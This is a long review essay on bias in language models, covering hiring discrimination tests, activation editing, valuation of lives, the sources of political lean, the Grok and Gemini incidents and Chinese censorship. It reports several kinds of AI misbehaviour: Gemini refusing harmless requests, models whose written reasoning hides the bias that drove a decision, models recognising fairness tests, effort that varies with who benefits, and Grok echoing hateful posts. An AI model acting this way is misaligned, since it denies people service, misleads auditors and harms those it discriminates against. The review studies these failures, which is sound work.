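A model that passes a simple test for discrimination can fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used a simple prompt to have models screen real IT résumés, with a warning not to discriminate. The gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

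When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps in these commercial models disappeared when they had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

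The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about welcoming people "from all backgrounds", which they had suspected of causing it. Another possible cause is that every one of these prompts told the model not to discriminate, which might lead a model to favor minorities. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used no such instruction and still found gaps in the same direction, though smaller ones.

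The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer who audited the screening tool by reading its reasons would have missed the problem in all 63 cases.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

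Because warnings in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to change what happens inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model treat the text as having more of that concept.

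The method finds a direction for race and another for sex, then removes the differences along them:

1. Run the model on simple synthetic texts about people from two groups, for example White and Black applicants, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, and scale the whole list to length one. This gives the direction, u.
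3. Work out where each group's average falls along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, shift every activation v so that it sits at the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the White average is at 6 and the Black average is at 2, so b is 4. Fragments at 5.5 and 1 both move to 4. Everything at right angles to the direction, which should include most of the model's information about the person's skills, doesn't change.

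Karvonen and Marks tried this edit on four open-weight models, and gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. When they replaced the names with membership of a university's alumni network, models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The edit mostly removed that gap too, although it was built from texts that stated or implied race in other ways.

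The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 and 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models (from 73.2% to 69.5%). A cruder version of the edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings with no gap to fix, the edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

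Only someone with access to a model's internals can edit them, so an employer using GPT-4o would have to ask OpenAI to do it. The edit also removes only the differences that someone has looked for. Karvonen and Marks looked for differences by race (Black versus White) and gender (male versus female), but not by age or disability.

### Dialect

Names are an obvious signal of race, and models may have learned to avoid showing bias in response to them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used a subtler signal. They gave models texts in African American English, the dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English, without stating the writer's race. They then asked the models what the writer was like and what should happen to them.

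Hofmann and colleagues found that the models they tested matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models' answers were much more positive. Training on human ratings seemed to improve the models' explicit statements about Black people but leave the prejudice against the dialect in place.

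Those models are now several generations old, and the name gap has since changed direction. The later university test by Karvonen and Marks also used an indirect cue, and the models favoured the Black candidates. But Howard is a well-regarded university, whereas many people wrongly take African American English for bad English, so a model could easily favour a link to Howard and still penalise the use of African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their own reassuring results come from names and may not carry over to dialect. The name tests therefore do not prove that newer models have lost this prejudice.

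### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they tested different models, but studies of the same model also disagree. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* reviews two studies of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

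The studies use different tasks, such as a yes-or-no decision, a score out of 100 or a salary estimate, and a model might favor women when deciding whom to interview but give them lower salary estimates. Some published effects also look larger than they are. Researchers often divide the gap between groups by the spread of the scores, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that when a model gives almost identical scores every time, the spread is so small that even a moderate gap produces a very large "effect size".

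The job matters too. Castleman and colleagues found that some models favoured Black and female candidates in certain occupations, including software engineering. Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the candidates the same and changed the job advert. In six small open-weight models, adverts full of words like "competitive" lowered women's scores, and phrases like "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of candidates who weren't White. (In the main test on sex the job titles changed along with the wording, so some of that effect may come from the jobs themselves.)

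Names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a researcher who compares a typically Black name with a typically White one may also be comparing a poorer-sounding person with a richer-sounding one. A different choice of names could change the result. Keita and colleagues built identities from names and affiliations, then tested how well models recognised them. Four models recognised the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time but the White ones only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that the identity was unclear. A gap between "Black" and "White" résumés in such a test may therefore arise because one résumé signals a racial identity and the other doesn't clearly signal any.

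Models can also detect when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates with identical applications and different names, and the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference, since they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. The rankings of candidates with different qualifications are more useful, as the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in those rankings either.

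In those disguised rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any race or sex did. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. All four of their models picked the better of two résumés more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Order effects harm applicants regardless of race, but they could disadvantage some groups if an employer always sorted candidates alphabetically.

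I think overcorrection is the most likely single reason that gaps now tend to favour Black and female candidates, since it would explain the timing and why the racial and gender gaps usually move together. Castleman and colleagues also read their results as a sign of "over-alignment". This is still a guess until someone compares the same model before and after post-training. If it's right, civil rights groups have a legitimate complaint about the bias models picked up in pretraining, and critics of "woke" AI have a legitimate complaint about how developers tried to remove it.

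### From the laboratory to the courtroom

How a gap found in an experiment affects applicants depends on what share of them the employer lets through, so the gap alone doesn't establish harm. If 50% of White candidates pass and the gap is 2 percentage points, the other group passes at 48%. The ratio is 0.96, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. If only 10% of White candidates pass, the same gap leaves the other group at 8%, and the ratio falls to 0.8, exactly at the threshold.

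The effect of a model's bias on hiring also depends on what recruiters do with its advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was moderately biased. Having a person approve every decision may therefore correct very little of the bias.

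*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether applicants can hold a software company responsible for such harm. In 2024, a federal court in California let Derek Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed, and in May 2025 it let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports the court's reasoning that these applicants shared a common injury, being "denied the right to compete on equal footing". The court did not decide whether Workday's software is biased. The law firm DWT (2025) explains that the standard is low at this first stage and that the court applies a stricter one once both sides have gathered evidence.

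In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On November 10, 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and to break up the group bringing the age claim, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings.

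Workday argues that it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. The plaintiffs object to three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match, and bring past applicants to recruiters' attention. Workday says that two companies built these features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim.

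The last point is serious, because an applicant whom the software never scored can't have lost a job to it. The experiments on ChatGPT and Claude give little help to either side, since they tested general-purpose models rather than Workday's features and mostly looked at race and sex, while the claim that has progressed furthest is about age. Workday's own records of whom its tools scored and what happened to those applicants would settle the matter. A hearing on whether to break up the group bringing the age claim is set for March 9, 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

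## Whether models value some groups' lives above others'

Hiring tests usually find gaps of a few percentage points between groups, but another kind of experiment has produced far larger numbers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, by the blogger Arctotherium (2025), applied the method to newer models and reported that GPT-5 valued white lives at a twentieth of non-white ones. Both studies calculated these rates rather than asking the models how many lives they would trade, so how much the rates mean depends on the steps of the calculation.

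### From choices to exchange rates

The researchers write a list of outcomes, such as "10 people from Nigeria are saved from terminal illness". They show the model two at a time, labelled A and B, and ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model has to answer with a single letter. Because its answers vary, they usually ask each question ten times, and they swap the order of the options. "Prefer" here means only that the model picks one outcome more often than the other.

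The next step turns these frequencies into numbers. Mazeika and colleagues use a random-utility model, which assumes that the value a model puts on an outcome varies from answer to answer around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance of picking outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ).

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns 0 into a 50% chance, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the choices, and each outcome's average is its utility.

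The researchers then fit a curve for each group that relates utility to the number of people, N:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility, so going from 10 people to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The slope, a, reflects how much the number of people affects the model's choices, and b reflects where the group ranks. The researchers drop any group whose curve fits badly. To get the exchange rate between two groups, they find the numbers of people at which the two curves reach the same utility.

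Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a model picks saving 10 people from country A over saving 10 from country B 76% of the time. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the square root in the formula is 1, and a utility gap of 0.7 gives that 76%. Suppose the curves are

U_A(N) = 0.5 ln N + 1.0 and U_B(N) = 0.5 ln N + 0.3.

To find the number of people from B, M, that has the same utility as 10 people from A, set the two equal:

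0.5 ln M + 0.3 = 0.5 ln 10 + 1.0, so M = 10 × e^(0.7/0.5) ≈ 41.

The exchange rate is about 4 to 1. If both curves instead have a slope of 0.25 and nothing else changes, the model still picks A 76% of the time, but M becomes 10 × e^(0.7/0.25) ≈ 164, and the rate rises to 16 to 1. The model favours country A as much as before and has only become less sensitive to the number of people. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that the number of lives has little effect on its choices.

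### What GPT-4o's choices implied

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models' preferences among 500 varied outcomes and found that the more capable models' choices were surprisingly consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. They concluded that these models have value systems and aren't just repeating scattered opinions from their training data.

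Mazeika and colleagues published GPT-4o's exchange rates between the lives of people of different nationalities. Nigerian lives ranked highest, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American ones. Arctotherium puts the ratio between the top and the bottom at about 20 to 1. In a separate comparison of religions, GPT-4o traded roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues call such results "deeply ingrained biases" and note that the same model may deny any preference between countries when asked directly.

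The nationality ranking runs roughly from the poorest country to the richest. This is consistent with both a bias against Western countries and a tendency to favour people who need help more.

### Race, sex and immigration status

In October 2025, the blogger Arctotherium ran the exchange-rate experiment on ten newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. Not every model got every test, because Arctotherium was paying for the queries. Every model except xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued white lives far below those of most other groups. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Chinese DeepSeek models valued all the non-white groups about equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person an eighth as much as saving a Black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. Kimi K2, another Chinese model, had the most extreme ratio, valuing one South Asian life as much as 799 white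 lives.

The gaps between the sexes were smaller but mostly disfavored men. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two-thirds of a woman's, and GPT-5 Nano, a small and less coherent model, valued it at a twelfth.

Most of the newer models did not reproduce GPT-4o's best-known result, its ranking of nationalities, although nearly all of them placed a low value on white lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its top nationality, only 33% more than the French, its lowest, and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Americans first. GPT-5 gave nationalities almost exactly equal value, though Arctotherium tested it with questions about deaths instead of people saved from illness.

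In the immigration results, almost every model put ICE agents at or near the bottom. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category, and about 7,000 times as highly as ICE agents, but ranked "illegal aliens" second from last. GPT-5 also valued "illegal aliens" far below "undocumented immigrants", although the two terms describe largely the same people. Rankings that depend so heavily on wording are hard to read as judgements about whose life matters more. They may instead reflect how each term is used in the training text.

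Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex, and valued an undocumented immigrant's life only 30% more than an ICE agent's. Arctotherium believes that xAI designed the model this way on purpose, but offers no direct evidence and acknowledges that training data from X, Musk's social network, could explain the result.

The news site Pirate Wires republished the analysis and ran follow-ups. *New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) summarised the first piece as showing that most models "massively prefer white men (and ice agents) to suffer more". That summary goes too far, because most of the questions were about whom to save, and no model assigned a positive value to the deaths of ICE agents. In one follow-up, on political affiliation, most models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists, as Arctotherium found.

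### Does the forced choice create the preference?

A person who thought all lives equal would want to answer "neither", which the prompt doesn't allow. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a neutral option changes the result, using GPT-4o and the 11 countries from the original chart. A four-point rating scale forced the model to lean towards one country in each pair, and a hierarchy of countries appeared. When a five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

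Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that models can express indifference even when they have to pick a letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities predict choices much better. So a model that was indifferent between Americans and Nigerians should produce a ratio near 1 to 1, as GPT-5 nearly did.

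GPT-4o may also answer "no preference" only because post-training taught it to. A recruiter who says that race makes no difference may still favour one race when choosing between two candidates. Khan and colleagues have shown that GPT-4o doesn't express the preference when it can answer "no preference", but not that the preference would be absent if it had to choose. Many real tasks don't force a choice, though, and a chatbot will usually be free to say that the lives are equal.

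### News, need and wording

Another objection is that the models may answer "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" as if it asked which piece of news is better. A report that someone in Nigeria, where malaria is common, was cured of the disease is simply good news. The same report from the United States also reveals that someone caught malaria there, which could be a sign of an outbreak. A reader who preferred the first report for this reason would not be placing a lower value on American lives.

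One critic reran the experiment with options that each stated who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from about 6 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, but the original wording had produced most of the gap between them.

*Utility Engineering*'s lead author replied that the team had meant to ask about states of the world, so a prompt that describes different states should give different utilities, and that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the malaria problem doesn't arise. To test whether health care differences explained the ranking, the team had also described the patients as people "who would otherwise die", and the exchange rates barely changed. That weakens the idea that the model was favouring people with less access to treatment. But he accepted that a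 model has no single utility function, and said that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

In the original study, GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different labels for the options, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated computer code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task, having five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall order of 50 outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the ratios between their utilities varied much more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for one pair in ten it was about 22 times. (These ratios divide one utility by another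 instead of comparing numbers of people, so they don't convert directly into lives.) Rankings of lives in different regions of the world were among the least stable.

The results also depend on the measure used. When Arctotherium asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about years of healthy life instead of terminal illness, the value it placed on white people rose from a small fraction of the value it placed on others to about half. When the questions were about deaths, the model valued Middle Easterners below white people, although many of its answers to those questions were unusable. The direction of a preference is worth taking seriously if it appears under several wordings, but a precise figure such as 20 to 1 is not.

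### Do the preferences affect what models do?

A model could favour one group on a questionnaire and still treat everyone alike in actual use. Mazeika and colleagues found some early evidence that questionnaire preferences are linked to behaviour. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions were also hypothetical, and answering them is very different from making a real decision.

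Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more practical test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the fitting procedure and found preferences just as coherent as before, with the fitted utilities correctly predicting about 94% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving people of a favoured nationality or religion, and others low.

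Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, with a margin of error that included 50%. When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, they preferred the result 77% of the time, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could tell good work from bad. When the prize was for a plainly harmful cause, models wrote worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no prize attached.

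Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of a motive that carries over to other tasks. This eases the worry that a model secretly works towards a world with fewer Americans, but it is less relevant to discrimination, which doesn't require such a motive. A model that advises a charity or ranks patients has to choose between people directly, and its preferences may affect those choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did their tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that how long models persisted at a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it.

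Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is closer to a real decision about lives because it involved emergency patients. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models than Arctotherium did and varied the patients' names instead of using labels such as "white". But if GPT-5's 20 to 1 ratio had carried over to medical decisions in its successors, it would almost certainly have shown up in a test of that size.

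## Where a model's political lean comes from

Most leading chatbots give left-of-centre answers when researchers test their politics. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, quotes Meta as saying that leading models "historically have leaned left". A model can lean this way without its developer intending it. A lean can come from its training text, from post-training, or from instructions someone adds at the end. The evidence is much better for deliberate instructions than for the other two sources, because companies have had to explain those instructions in public.

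### The text a model learns from

A few developers publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can check it for slant. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about a million documents from the datasets behind three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66:1 to 2.55:1. The labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

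Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models' opinions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. They scored the documents on each issue as

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

so 300 documents for a policy and 100 against it would give 0.5. To score the models, they asked each one about 239 statements from European voting guides, 2,160 times per statement. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

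These correlations are strong, but each rests on only eight issues, and Pythia's was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say the correlations don't establish cause. Testing for cause would require training the same model twice on different mixes of text, which is expensive. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) also links models' opinions to their training text. It compared models' opinions on US Supreme Court cases with their training text and with survey responses, and found that they matched the text much better.

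Why the training text leans left is less clear. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, points out that journalists and academics lean left on average, and that studies have found some left-leaning bias in Wikipedia. But journalists' and academics' writing is probably a small part of a model's training data, and Rozado leaves the question open.

### From base model to chatbot

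Researchers can look for the effect of post-training by comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the chatbot a developer makes from it. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found that base models leaned right and moved left after post-training, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). Most newer studies don't find that base models lean right. Rozado tested six base models and 20 chatbots, and found that the base models leaned mildly left and the chatbots leaned further left. But base models often ramble, which can obscure any lean they have, so Rozado accepts that the difference between the two groups may be an artefact of the measurement.

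*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared three models before and after post-training and found a small or moderate effect on most questions. On a few, such as stay-at-home parenting, the direction flipped. Ceron and colleagues could examine every stage only for OLMo 3, whose base version already leaned the same way as the finished one. Its post-training data contained fewer political documents than its pretraining data, but they were more lopsided, with about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the example answers. Post-training seems to strengthen a lean more often than it creates one.

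A slight preference among the people who rate answers could be enough to do this. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for what training against a reward model aims at:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z.

β sets how hard the training pursues the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that a base model gives a progressive and a conservative answer equally often, and that the reward model scores the progressive one a single point higher. With β at 1, the odds become e to 1, and the progressive answer appears 73% of the time. With β at 3, it appears 95% of the time.

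It is uncertain whether raters really have such a preference. Rozado suggests that they may follow prevailing cultural norms or guess what their employer wants. Ratings can also be fragile. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The study did not look at party politics.

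Reward models also carry over values from the model they are built on. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "Freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "Love". The difference held even when both kinds learned from identical ratings. These are moral values, not party positions, but the result means a developer who recruits a balanced group of raters may still get a reward model with a slant.

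Post-training can also hide a political lean. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 unfinished sentences before and after post-training. The base model took sides, though not always the same side. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model gave arguments from both sides. Tam also tracked a direction in the model's activations that separates the tweets of Republican members of Congress from those of Democrats. After post-training, the sentences spanned less than a quarter of their former range along this direction, but the direction remained, and pushing the activations along it could still produce partisan text. The study covers one small model from 2024, and Tam located the direction in the post-trained version, which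 makes the base model's scores harder to interpret.

### How little data it takes

The best evidence that training data can cause a political lean comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions with two sets of answers, one favouring free markets and the other favouring intervention. Both sets used dry academic prose, were factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians. Training on the free-market answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, and training on the interventionist answers moved it to the left, including on topics the data didn't cover, such as criminal justice and the environment.

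Training a model on musical preferences can also shift its politics. After Graham and colleagues trained the model on 100 answers that preferred country music, its score for extreme content on questions designed to draw out hard-right views rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. They think the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and then expresses the other opinions that person would likely hold. The same thing happened with 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant, so a company could give its office assistant a political slant without noticing.

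By contrast, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on that test, but that it made no difference whether the training data was political. Graham and colleagues' design is more convincing because they trained models on opposite answers to the same questions and got opposite shifts. They also confirmed the effect on tests that didn't rely on another model's judgement. But the disagreement is a reason not to assume that every slanted dataset will have such a large effect.

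### Does truth lean left?

The 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues predates today's chatbots but is still central to the argument over whether a left lean is a fault. They trained 12 types of reward model, using base models of three sizes and four sets of true and false statements, which covered encyclopaedia facts, science, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 cases, and larger models usually leaned further left.

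Hidden political content can't easily explain this lean, because Fulay and colleagues found very little of it and removed it. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones merely shared some wording, such as more negatives. A simple model that uses only short runs of words reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, but not for the other three collections.

Hagendorff thinks a left-leaning bias is inevitable. An honest model has to accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. A harmless model has to avoid hateful and exclusionary language, which is a progressive priority. On this view, removing the bias would make a model less honest and more harmful.

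The results by topic don't fit the honesty explanation very well. If respect for scientific evidence caused the lean, it should have been greatest on climate change, but in the reward models trained on true statements it was only moderate there. The lean was strongest on labour unions, which facts alone can't show to be good or bad, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

A likelier explanation is that the reward models learned in pretraining to associate careful, factual writing with the politics of the people who tend to produce it. That would fit what Christian and colleagues found about inherited values, but nobody has tested it directly. The political statements could also explain the result, since GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have written the left-leaning ones better.

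Hagendorff is on firmer ground with harmlessness, because a rule against exclusionary language does reflect a moral view, and some conservatives would weigh it against loyalty or tradition. But "inevitable" is too strong. Defensible economics answers were enough to move GPT-4.1 to the right, and its accuracy on a maths test stayed within a point of where it had been. (Some of the right-leaning versions also endorsed pseudoscience about race and IQ, which helps Hagendorff's case, although a left-leaning version argued for political violence.)

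### Gemini's images

In February 2024, the image generator in Google's Gemini app produced pictures of historical figures that were racially diverse when the real people were not. Three weeks after launch, Google stopped it from generating people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned the app so that someone who asked for football players would not see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

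Google made the images diverse on purpose but didn't intend the absurd results. It was correcting a real weakness of image generators but set no limits on the correction. Developers may have done much the same with the hiring preferences that now favour Black and female names. Raghavan doesn't describe the tuning in detail, so outsiders can't tell at which stage it happened. He also doesn't explain why nobody at Google had tried asking for a historical figure.

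### Grok's instructions

The problems with xAI's Grok are easier to trace because they mostly came from its system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how, on May 14, 2025, Grok began answering questions on X about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. According to IT-Online, xAI said an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company had given a similar explanation for the February change to Grok's prompt. This time it restored the earlier prompt, started publishing its prompts and promised to stop employees changing them without review. Also in May, Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

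Over the July 4 weekend, xAI deliberately instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". On July 8, Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler".

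Many people blamed the new lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI instead blamed old instructions, which it said a code update had restored by mistake for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the prompt to find the cause and identified three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes in full. They instructed Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok matched it. This is an extreme case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what the user seems to want. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

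xAI insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. That is only half convincing. A prompt can draw out only what a model is able to write, and experts told Czopek that Grok's training, partly on posts from X, had probably contributed. xAI also kept the line about politically incorrect claims, but now required them to be "well substantiated with empirical evidence", as The Decoder reports.

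A model can also pick up a political slant without being given a political instruction. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to match the company's position. xAI disclosed this behavior in a statement that Willison quotes, and changed the prompt to stop it.

### Censorship in Chinese models

In China, the government sets a model's political direction by law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. They also ban content that incites people to subvert the state or split the country. Under a 2024 standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set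 of permitted ones.

A developer can meet such targets at any stage, by removing documents before pretraining, rewarding refusals in post-training, or adding instructions and filters. The choice of stage matters to users abroad because someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the developer's filters but still gets whatever the model learned in training.

The simplest way to test for political lean is to count refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages and found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Claude and GPT, both American, refused more often when the questions were in Chinese. But a refusal isn't always censorship, because a model may not know who someone is.

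A model's overall refusal rate is weak evidence of its political lean. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, less than GPT-4.1 at 3.9%. DeepSeek differed from GPT-5 in the category it refused most, which was sensitive topics in China, such as freedom of speech and the persecution of intellectuals. Even that difference isn't conclusive, because the researchers' emulation of ChatGPT also refused that category most.

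Many restricted answers don't look like refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and counted deflections as well as refusals. In a deflection, the model sends the user to official channels, hedges heavily or otherwise avoids helping. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would miss them, and an audit only in English would find few. The gap might come from training aimed at Chinese users or from Chinese web text that the state had already censored. Omissions are harder to detect than deflections, because a tester has to know what a complete answer would have included.

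### Training for even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI say they train their models not to take sides. Since early 2024 Anthropic has rewarded answers that more closely match "character traits", which are short first-person descriptions of how Claude should behave. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several. In one, Claude tries to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". In another, it respects "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. This second trait is evidence against Hagendorff's claim that the major labs give their models no instructions to honour tradition.

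In its system prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would recognise. The company says the prompt can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method".

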